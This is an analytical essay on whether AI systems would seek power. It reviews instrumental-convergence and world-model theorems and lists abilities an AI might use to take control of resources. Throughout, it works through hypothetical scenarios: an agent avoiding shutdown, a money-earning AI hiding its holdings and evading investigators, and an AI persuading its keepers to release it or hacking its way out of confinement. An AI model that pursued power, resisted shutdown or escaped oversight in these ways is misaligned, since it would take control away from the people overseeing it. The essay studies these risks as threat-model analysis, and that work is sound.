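Thorstad grants that developers accidentally give machines bad goals on a small scale. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he points out that wrong goals need not be dangerous, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would hardly be a threat. Catastrophe would require a much worse error. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm, which he calls rapid swamping. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect either,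 partly because language models already show a high degree of moral understanding.

Thorstad has three objections to using Turner's theorem to fill this gap. The theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't easily stop a system already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the system would try. An agent could equally want to stay switched on to save the whales.

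He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favor going there, which would give developers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If we reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, we admit that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown relied on that number.

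Thorstad's last objection is that the swaps are informative only if a slightly different design or training could easily have produced them. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most ways of swapping those values would make it avoid shutdown, but it will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares this with helping an old lady across the street. He could rob, blackmail or murder her instead, so most ways of swapping the values he places on these options would favor some crime, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up wanting to commit one.

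These are strong objections to treating the theorem as a forecast, but they weaken the argument about the paperclip maximizer less. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank out of concern for things that this machine doesn't value. It gives them zero weight, which is the extreme case of catastrophic underweighting. If it recognizes that taking a resource would produce more paperclips, it has no competing final goal to give it a reason not to take it. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Turner's theorem shows whether anyone would build or accidentally train such a machine.

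### How much can we predict without knowing the goal?

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that the argument works even for goals picked at random. In a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, and a paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to examine what an agent with such goals would choose. He concludes that we should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival or its acquisition of resources.

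Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that he deals mostly with single decisions, while the dangerous cases involve a sequence of them. The small case above shows why this matters. If the agent landed in one of the nine states at random instead of choosing, and we drew the rewards evenly between 0 and 1, the door would be better only half the time, because its advantage comes from the second choice. Gallow does find some tendency to preserve options in sequences of decisions, according to Thorstad, but he argues that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

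*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of the argument Thorstad makes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that we know almost nothing about which outcomes it values. If one position offers every set of probabilities that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to doing this, though Tarsney admits that the comparison involves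 a good deal of idealization.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then we may not be able to predict an agent's choice from how much power each option gives it. His proof compares two kinds of agent, each choosing between two options that affect ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will take the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome makes success certain, while the second option would give it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome will take the second option, which gives it a 3 in 12 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. No ranking of the two options by power can predict both choices.

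Tarsney thinks the predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. They may be of little use in a world where even the strongest agents face rivals and pursuing power is risky. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when it might well fail. The small case gives a rough estimate, again with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose going through the door succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. The best of the nine rewards averages 0.9, so the chance that the gamble beats A is 0.9 × *q*. The agent gambles 45% of the time if its chance of success is 50%, and only 9% of the time if its chance is 10%. A maximizer that sees its present position as nearly worthless would gamble at much lower chances of success.

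Gaining power needn't mean taking it from others either. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each could have any topping by asking for it. All of them therefore have absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent usually gains control partly by reducing another's. The bank-balance system and the hospital are in this position if they both need the same computers.

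### "As many as possible" and "one hundred"

An AI with a narrow goal lacks one reason for restraint. People who care about fairness as well as money sacrifice something they value when they steal, but the paperclip maximizer does not. It can still behave well to avoid the consequences of misconduct. Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess and notes that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. A machine of this kind would be safe only while people could ensure that it would lose more than it gained from misconduct.

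A narrow goal can also be very easy to satisfy. "Make one hundred paperclips" is as narrow as "make as many paperclips as possible", since both concern only paperclips, but an ordinary workshop could make one hundred in an afternoon. The two goals also justify very different risks. Suppose a machine has one hundred paperclips and could try to seize a factory, with a 1% chance of ending up with a million paperclips and a 99% chance that people will stop it and melt down the ones it has. The attempt would yield 10,000 paperclips on average, so a machine designed to make as many as possible would go ahead. A machine designed to make only one hundred would be trading near-certain success for a 1% chance, so it would leave the factory alone.

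Bostrom nevertheless warns that a limited goal may not limit the resources a machine seeks. His example is a machine that maximizes the expected success of its plan to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. He says it would do this only if acquiring the resources had no relevant drawback for it. If our machine is already 99.9% sure that it has its hundred, further checking can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it should refuse any plan that adds more than that to the risk of losing them. A machine that people could easily defeat would therefore have good reason to leave them alone, but one that could take what it wanted at almost no risk would have much less. This means that limiting the number of paperclips protects people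 least from the most powerful machines.

The limit also has to cover the right things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a goal closed-ended if its content is restricted in time or space, as with "have fun tonight", and open-ended if it isn't, as with "maximize pleasure".

| Goal | Limits it contains | What more resources could add |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | None | More paperclips |
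| Make one hundred paperclips | Number | A little more certainty about the count |
| Keep one hundred paperclips safe forever | Number | Protection against every future threat to them |
| Make one hundred paperclips by Friday for under $10, then stop | Number, time and spending | Very little that the goal allows |

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists the goal of using as few resources as possible among the rare cases in which an AI might not try to expand.

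Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss an objection from the philosopher Nate Sharadin, who argues that seeking extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than seeking moderate power. Disempowering humanity would have drawbacks, and a machine may have more direct ways to achieve its goal. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that a machine able to do many things at once could use the direct method and seek power as well. Both replies depend on people posing little threat to the system. For a weaker system, or one with a closed-ended goal, Sharadin's objection seems hard to answer.

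They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. The bank-balance system shows why this is plausible. It was instructed to increase the balance, and it could literally follow that instruction by earning one dollar and stopping. It would then not compete with the hospital for computers, but its owners would probably change the instruction because they were paying for continued growth.

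## What must an optimizer know about the world to win?

A machine that could make more paperclips with the hospital's computers still has to get hold of them. Its success depends partly on how well it predicts the results of its actions, and researchers have long disagreed about how much prediction intelligent behaviour requires. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought a machine could act intelligently by repeatedly checking its surroundings and reacting to them, without storing a model of them. If he is right, the bank-balance system might outmanoeuvre a bank without knowing much about banks.

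Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that counts against Brooks, at least for agents that can reach many different goals over many steps. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people now use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. For Richens and colleagues, the environment has a list of possible states and a list of actions, and each action in each state has some probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error. For the bank-balance system, one of them might be the probability that a $50,000 transfer from a new account gets the account frozen.

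### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem is about agents that can accept different goals. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals to reach in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. "Open an account, then deposit money, then rent a server" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can, and its depth is then that of the longest alternative.

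The failure rate, *δ*, compares the agent with the best possible one. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. An agent can therefore meet this standard even if it usually fails at a goal that is nearly impossible for every agent.

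Suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is more than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate of every *P*, with an error no larger than this:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Probability of the event, P | Goal depth, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
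| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

An agent with *δ* = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent. If it does at least that well at depth 501, its choices are still enough to estimate a 50% probability to within 0.10. An agent that is unreliable at very long tasks may therefore need as good a model as one that is reliable at shorter ones.

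The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. For an event with a 1% chance, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02, so the agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is. Such an error could ruin a real plan, because if each transfer has an independent 1% chance of alerting an investigator, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 transfers will do so. At depth 501, the error is at most 0.007, so an agent that met the standard could no longer treat the alert as impossible.

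### Reading the model off the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent is given a choice between two goals, and we observe which one it pursues. Suppose a bank flags a certain kind of transfer with probability 0.3, and the agent has to make that transfer 20 times, starting from the same position each time. With its first action, the agent must commit to having either at most *r* transfers flagged or more than *r*.

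If *r* is 0, "more than 0" is almost certain to come true, and if *r* is 20, "at most 20" is certain to. So as we raise *r* from 0 to 20, an agent that always picks the likelier result will switch at some point from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*". Here it switches at 6, because the chance of six or fewer flags is 61%, while the chance of five or fewer is only 42%. An observer who sees the switch at 6 can infer that the bank flags between about 28% and 33% of these transfers. More transfers would narrow the range. If the agent sometimes makes the worse choice, the switching point becomes less certain, which is why *δ* appears in the formula.

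The observer never has to look inside the agent, so the theorem applies to any design. But for the same reason, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information needed to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan. In principle, an enormous table of memorized responses would satisfy the theorem if the responses were good enough.

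The team tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on records of random movement through it, and longer records let the agent reach deeper goals. The agent always failed completely at some goals, so it never met the theorem's standard. The team could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which roughly halved whenever the goal depth quadrupled, as the formula would predict. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on an agent being equally competent at every goal. However, an environment with 20 states is far simpler than tic-tac-toe, let alone a banking system.

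Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need such a model if it optimizes only the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The bank-balance system could always choose the bank least likely to freeze its account without knowing whether the risk was 1% or 60%. But it would need to know the risk to decide whether a plan that takes forty payments is worth starting.

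### Hidden information and missing pieces

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the whole state. A contest over resources would probably violate the last three assumptions. Banks change their fraud checks after a theft. Once its owners have switched it off, the agent can't reach any other state by its own actions. And it may not be able to see whether someone is investigating it.

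*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and that it never chooses at random. Agents that randomize reveal less. An observer would learn nothing from an agent that tossed a coin between the two results in the transfer example, and its failure rate there would never exceed one half, so the new proof covers only agents with *δ* below one half. The guarantee is also weaker. For a 50% event with *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error at depth 51 rises from 0.11 to about 0.19. Cifuentes separately shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomize and sees everything. For example, an observer could ask it to choose between having the next few transfers all flagged and having a longer run all pass.

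Cifuentes explains why an agent that can't see where it is must still know how its world works. The goals in the proof concern the true state of the world, and the agent can reach them by moving at random for as long as necessary, perhaps without noticing when it does. Its only real decision is the first one, about which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for delay, as it would be in any real contest. The result can also fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, if the bank-balance system's goal were a high number on its screen, it might need to know only what changes the number, not where the money is.

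*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach to hidden information that fits a contest better. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and only has to do well on average. Suppose the bank's website looks the same whether or not an investigator opened a file last week, but the next transfer has a 90% chance of getting the account frozen if there is a file and 10% if there isn't. If both cases are equally common, a system that can't tell them apart will bet correctly half the time. A system that remembers last week's phone call from the bank could be right 90% of the time. Nayebi proves that doing well on bets like this requires a memory that distinguishes such cases.

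The requirement covers only distinctions that affect the agent's success because, as Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about accuracy. It proves that an agent that is less than optimal and decides only from the present state will exceed any allowed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore examines what an agent must know about each transition separately. For example, completing a purchase online might depend on logging in, choosing the right item and submitting the form. An agent that predicts these steps well can succeed even if its model of the rest of the site is completely wrong.

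In a contest, however, an opponent can influence which parts of the model matter. KataGo's mistake about large rings of stones was harmless until an opponent started to build games around it. A court, a bank or a rival firm could similarly lead the bank-balance system into situations that it predicts badly, if they can identify them.

### One goal in a changing world

The theorem about general agents concerns agents that can switch between many goals. A paperclip maximizer has only one final goal, so an earlier result may fit it better. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with a fixed goal that must keep making good decisions after its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise.

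Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't prescribe drugs at random to see what happens. To judge who is at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases cause the symptoms she sees. This knowledge is a causal model, which predicts what would happen if something outside the system changed one part of it. Knowing that two things usually occur together isn't enough. The bank-balance system might detect, for instance, that customer complaints and regulators' inquiries rise together. To predict whether closing the main complaints website would reduce the inquiries, it would have to know whether the complaints were causing them.

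Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every change in a large set, its choices reveal the causal structure of everything that affects its success, except in a few finely balanced cases. If it falls slightly short of optimal, its choices reveal an approximate model that may leave out weak causes. The approximation improves as the agent gets closer to optimal.

Because the model has to cover whatever affects the goal, a narrow goal can require broad knowledge. Many things affect the supply of paperclips, including steel prices, electricity and any person who could close the factory. But the theorem doesn't imply that the machine would learn whether people find a melody sad, unless that affected how many paperclips it made. Richens and Everitt also show that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to pursue any other goal that depends on the same parts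 of the world.

They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model. The claim covers only robust control, so it doesn't flatly contradict Dennett's "competence without comprehension". The cuckoo chick's trick succeeds without a causal model because warblers react the same way each time, but the chick has no way to respond when a person lifts it out of the nest.

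The proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as sorting patients by risk, whereas almost every move in a contest affects what the other side does next. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases, but they haven't proved it. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every part of its environment, but a system could win a particular contest that involved only a few such changes.

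### Why the "good regulator" theorem shows less

People sometimes try to settle the question with *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a paper that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Writers still cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, fully accepts this claim but denies that such a model would make a machine conscious.

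The title overstates what the paper proves. According to Richens and Everitt, the theorem establishes only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be trivial. If a heater's only job is to keep a pipe from freezing, and full power always works, then a heater stuck at full power is a perfect regulator, even though its setting carries no information about the weather. Nayebi notes that such a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task needs coordination over several steps.

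*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version of the result using different definitions. It shows that we can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But it proves only that this interpretation is possible, and a simpler one may be more useful. We could say the stuck heater believes it is always cold outside, but this wouldn't help us predict how it would handle a new task.

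The 1970 theorem therefore can't show that an AI must understand people to take control of resources. The newer theorems come closer because they assume an agent that succeeds at many tasks, which it could not do with a constant policy.

### What a contest with people would require

Even the newer theorems do not show that a winner must have an accurate model. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible one, but the bank-balance system only has to beat the people who oppose it, and they make bad predictions too. If it starts with far more money than they have, it can make many mistakes and still win. It might also win a single encounter by knowing one thing its opponents have overlooked, as the weak Go program did against KataGo.

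Keeping control is likely to require more knowledge. The system would have to complete a long series of steps while people responded to each one, and the theorems show that good predictions are necessary for long tasks. Suppose it tries to buy the hospital's computers. It has to predict what price the hospital would accept, whether doctors would protest, and how the price would change once other buyers noticed. If it relies on a contract instead, it has to predict how a judge would interpret it. If it steals the computers, it has to predict who would notice and how soon. Much of what it needs to know is what people think and intend, and those people will also be trying to predict what it does.

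An optimizer would not have to learn all of this by trial and error. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a system that learns to predict the text may also learn something about how people react. There are many accounts of lawsuits, strikes and bank frauds, but none of people responding to an AI that has taken control of a hospital's computers, and predictions based on older cases might fail there.

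Richens and colleagues also conclude that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. It will have to learn some of what it needs as it goes, and how fast it can do this depends on its environment. The bank-balance system, for example, can't learn how an appeal court will rule before the court sits. Secrecy and slow procedures may therefore protect people even from a system that thinks much faster than they do.

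In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes three properties of the AI systems that worry him. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models cover what would follow from gaining or losing power.

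Strategic awareness is much narrower than human-like understanding. The bank-balance system would need to know that its owners can revoke its passwords, that a court can seize its servers, and that a second bank account might survive the loss of the first. It could know all this and still explain a poem badly. AlphaZero has no strategic awareness, because the positions it evaluates don't include the people who run its computers.

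Carlsmith's condition applies to systems that seek power as part of a plan. A trading program might gain a large share of a market by accident, without any model of what that share lets it do. It would probably have trouble keeping the share once regulators intervened, because it would have no model of why the share was worth defending or what threatened it.

### Predicting a value without sharing it

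The system has to predict some facts about what people value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a judge will block its purchase of the computers because she thinks the sale is unfair to patients. To estimate that figure, the system may need to know what she considers unfair. It might have to predict that she would care about postponed operations but not about inconvenience to the hospital's accountants. The system can predict all this without caring whether operations are postponed.

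The theorems support this distinction because they treat the goal and the world model separately. The same 80% would be useful to a system that wanted the hospital to keep its computers and to one that wanted to take them. The first might send the judge evidence about the postponed operations, while the second might offer the hospital a private settlement before the hearing. Similarly, a con artist who preys on lonely widowers needs to know a great deal about grief and trust, but he would be worse at defrauding them if he shared their concern for their savings.

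We often predict other people by imagining how we would feel in their place. A machine that valued nothing we value would have to find another way, so it might predict people badly. The theorems show that good enough choices contain predictions, but they don't specify how an agent must arrive at them. A system could learn from records of what judges have decided, but its predictions might be poor in cases unlike any in the records. In those cases, a person could still ask what she would want if she were the patient.

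Nayebi's results are relevant to one version of this objection, that the machine would need emotions. To do well in changing conditions, an agent must track which conditions it is in when the right choice depends on them. The bank-balance system, for example, might keep a lasting internal signal that the bank has become suspicious, which would make the system more cautious about every payment. Nayebi compares such signals to emotions because they influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

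An accurate model of what people value would therefore be a considerable advantage in a contest over resources, and perhaps a necessity in a long one. These theorems can't show whether acquiring such a model would change the system's own goals, because they take those goals as given.

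## Which abilities would be enough to take control of resources?

An AI might take control of resources without being good at everything, because a judge, a bank and a rival buyer would each test a different part of what it knows. The best-known list of the skills that would matter is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six tasks that would help a system take control. Bostrom says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the corresponding "superpower". He listed tasks because he thought an IQ score would not help. If we learned that a future machine had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know what it could do, and it might only be a bundle of programs for solving IQ tests.

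### Bostrom's six superpowers

| Superpower | Skills involved | Use in a contest over resources |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving thinking | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals despite intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and persuading them | Recruiting helpers, or talking its keepers into releasing it |
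| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing money and computing power, escaping confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology | Building weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom sets a very high standard for these superpowers. To have the hacking superpower, a system must be far better than the security experts it faces, and the same goes for strategizing and manipulation. For the other three, it must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so a program that earned more than any bank in the world would still not have the economic superpower.

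He argues that a system with one superpower could use it to get others. The clearest case is intelligence amplification, because a system that can improve its own mind could give itself any ability it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. A system that was only a great strategist might have to rely on people, for example by getting human programmers to choose it as the AI they try to make smarter. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group post about this chapter, suggests that a persuasive system could talk AI researchers into helping it, and thinks that a lot of money and human-level persuasion would probably be enough.

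Bostrom isn't sure that a system could have some of the superpowers for long without gaining the rest. Each seems "AI-complete" to him, meaning that a machine with that one ability would be about as hard to build as one with general intelligence. A possible exception is an AI that only designs molecular machinery. But even this system might have to interpret its users' requests, predict how its designs would behave in the real world, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. The argument that one superpower leads to the other five therefore depends on the system already knowing a good deal about programming, laboratories or people.

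It would also need time. Bostrom says that a system without competitors could eventually acquire every ability it lacked, as long as it started above a certain threshold. He thinks the threshold is low. One could even argue, he says, that humans passed it when they had only stone axes and fire, if they are imagined as united, patient and careful about the risk of extinction. In a contest, though, opponents can act before the system has acquired the abilities it lacks. If the bank-balance system plans to master contract law over the next two years and the hospital sues next month, the system will have to fight the case with what it knows now.

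One of Yudkowsky's scenarios, which Bostrom retells, suggests that a dangerous system's skills could be very uneven. An AI works out how to design proteins that assemble into tiny machines, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to mix them through payment, blackmail or deception. Bostrom points out that only the science requires more than human intelligence. Swindlers already persuade gullible strangers, and a human came up with the plan. On this account, the system needs one superhuman ability, but it also needs several ordinary ones. A program that only predicted the shapes of proteins, however accurately, couldn't order the ingredients or persuade anyone to mix them.

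### Crucial capabilities

An AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if only some abilities are needed to take control. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world, which he calls "crucial capabilities". It might be hopeless in many domains, so it wouldn't count as superintelligent, but we would have as much reason to worry about it as about an AI that did. According to *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter he is summarizing, crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

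A machine only has to lead in the abilities that decide the contest, which answers critics who say that intelligence has many dimensions and that no machine will lead in all of them. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but he says that other such abilities no doubt exist and doesn't claim to know which ones would be decisive. He also doubts that anyone could specify a fixed level of skill that makes a system dangerous. For example, how skilled at biological attack a system must be to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are.

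Sotala distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is enough for complete world domination. A *major strategic advantage*, Sotala's term, is enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths. The second requires much less, since a person of ordinary intelligence who is authorized to use a country's nuclear weapons could already start a world war.

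A system with only a major strategic advantage could do terrible damage without gaining control of any resources. Two of the three capabilities that Sotala focuses on are mainly means of attack, so they are little help in working out which abilities an AI would need to gain control.

A weak AI might still try to take control of resources. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of success this year, but expects that chance to fall to 2% by next year because a rival AI will be far ahead. If it cares only about success, it should act now. Sotala describes a world in which several such systems attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

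### A system that can only earn money

Suppose somebody builds a system that is far better than any person at earning money online and poor at everything else. If it starts with $10,000 and doubles its money every month, it has about $10 million after ten months, $10.5 billion after twenty and $1.3 trillion after twenty-seven. No real strategy could keep this up, because very large trades move prices against the trader and people stop doing business with someone who always wins. But even on these generous assumptions, the system makes more than 99% of the $1.3 trillion after the twentieth month, when it would already be too rich to escape notice.

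Long before then, it could rent computers, pay for advertising, and hire programmers, accountants and lobbyists who never meet their employer. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* points out that an AI that could only trade might still grow explosively by paying people to do the work it can't do itself.

An AI that earned money to buy resources would need people from the start. The law generally doesn't let a program own land, open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. The AI could hold cryptocurrency with only a secret key, but a power company will usually want a customer it can sue. So a human director, or a company with human directors, would legally own most of what the AI bought, and the director could steal it. The risk would be greater if the AI were poor at judging people, because thieves would want to work for it.

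The earner can hire experts for what it doesn't know, and this works best when it can check the result. It doesn't have to know how a server works because it can see at once whether the server runs. It is much harder to see whether a legal arrangement will survive a lawsuit in three years, and a bad lawyer may sound just like a good one. If the earner needs sound advice in five separate fields, and has at most an 80% chance of finding a good adviser in each, it has at most a 33% chance of getting all five right. It could pay for second opinions, but then it would have to decide between lawyers who disagree.

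For an AI that can earn money, ignorance of physical production may be the easiest kind of ignorance to overcome. Shareholders routinely control factories they couldn't run, because the firm's managers run them. The AI could buy a controlling stake in a company that makes transformers and judge the managers by their profits. It might overpay, or miss a safety problem that later closes the plant, but people who invest in industries they don't understand run the same risks, and some of them do well.

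The law would be more dangerous to an AI earning money online. Some of the most profitable online strategies are crimes, such as trading on stolen information and placing fake orders to move a price. If the AI considers prices but not courts, these crimes will look like ordinary opportunities to it. A good compliance officer would warn it, but the AI would first have to realize it needed one and then accept advice that cost it money. A single order from a judge could freeze everything it held in the banks of that judge's country.

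The hardest obstacle is politics, as readers of *Superintelligence 8* recognized when they argued over a similar case. One feared that a share-trading AI might make trillions of dollars, which would give the people who controlled it dangerous power. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. Buyers would then have to sign for shares on paper, in person, to prove that they weren't robots. A third thought that the trading could still badly disrupt the economy.

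The Hunt brothers' silver purchases are a milder precedent for the second reader's view. In 1979 and 1980, the brothers, heirs to Texas oil money, bought up a large share of the world's silver. The New York exchange restricted new purchases, the price collapsed, and the brothers lost a fortune, even though they were well connected and had expert lawyers. The earner would have the money but wouldn't know whom to call or what to offer, and might not expect the rules to change at all.

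The earner could try to avoid notice by dividing its money among hundreds of companies, but devising that plan requires strategic awareness, which it lacks by assumption. If it also had an average person's grasp of law and politics, it would be much more formidable. Many tycoons with roughly that combination have gained lasting influence over newspapers, land and governments. As originally described, the earner could probably become very rich and cause a great deal of trouble, but it would have a poor chance of keeping control once people tried to take it back.

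### Could anything be so good at one thing and so bad at the rest?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019), an essay for The New York Times, that the parts of human intelligence are so closely integrated that they can't easily be separated. She finds it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack basic common sense, and she criticizes examples that assume it could, such as Russell's climate-control system that is told to lower carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of all the people.

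Common sense here could mean knowing what the people who gave the order would want. The climate system might have plenty of that and still get rid of people, since it can predict values without sharing them. Mitchell has a much stronger case if common sense means knowing how things ordinarily work, since a system that didn't know that people defend themselves would probably fail to get rid of them.

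How much Mitchell's objection matters depends on how the earner makes money. A program that only places orders on an exchange works with prices, a short list of permitted actions and quick feedback, which is fairly close to a game. AlphaZero became superb at board games under such conditions with no common sense. But if the earner also runs shops, negotiates with suppliers and writes software for clients, it has to handle complaints, vague instructions and people who lie. It couldn't be far better than people at all this and remain poor at everything else, because the work includes many of those other tasks. The objection therefore makes it hard to believe that an earner could do such varied work without common sense. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because an earner with common sense would be harder to stop.

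Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more sweeping objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate one of a complex system such as a brain or a society, because these systems keep changing in ways that make their past an unreliable guide to their future. On this view, a program trained on old elections and lawsuits would fail when people did something new, and no program would ever have general intelligence.

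*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, collects some replies to Landgrebe and Smith. William Rapaport says that their results show only what present techniques can do, and that they rest on disputable assumptions about what general intelligence requires. Matteo Colombo and Gualtiero Piccinini think we don't understand general intelligence well enough to be confident either way, and Bales agrees. Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, also argues that machines will not master human language. They could reply that fluent conversation isn't mastery, but that makes it harder to say which practical abilities their argument rules out.

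Even if nobody can model a society fully, an AI only has to beat opponents who can't do so either. An AI that trades for money would have an edge if it predicted next week's prices slightly better than other traders. The argument that societies can't be fully modeled is more persuasive for long plans. If an AI has to foresee how voters, courts and foreign governments will react to one another over ten years, small errors will accumulate, and it may do no better than the people it opposes.

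### Does power come from intelligence at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's environment. They say people today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. They argue that what an AI can do will similarly depend on what people let it use, so they favour limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Ernest Davis raised a related doubt in his review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had said that a slightly better brain made humans dominant. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, without dominating us.

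Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion by separating intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. A program that may only recommend a payment has much less power than one that may make it. But a written rule against making payments offers little protection if the program has the password or a tired employee approves everything it recommends.

These authors are right that a brilliant system on an isolated computer controls very little. But access can change, and intelligence can help a system gain more of it. The earner begins with $10,000 and an internet connection, and uses them to gain far more access than anyone meant to give it. People also give access away. Sotala lists several reasons why an AI's creators might release it or put it in charge of a company, including competition from other firms and confidence that it is safe. He adds that an AI could be in control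 while officially only giving advice, if the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

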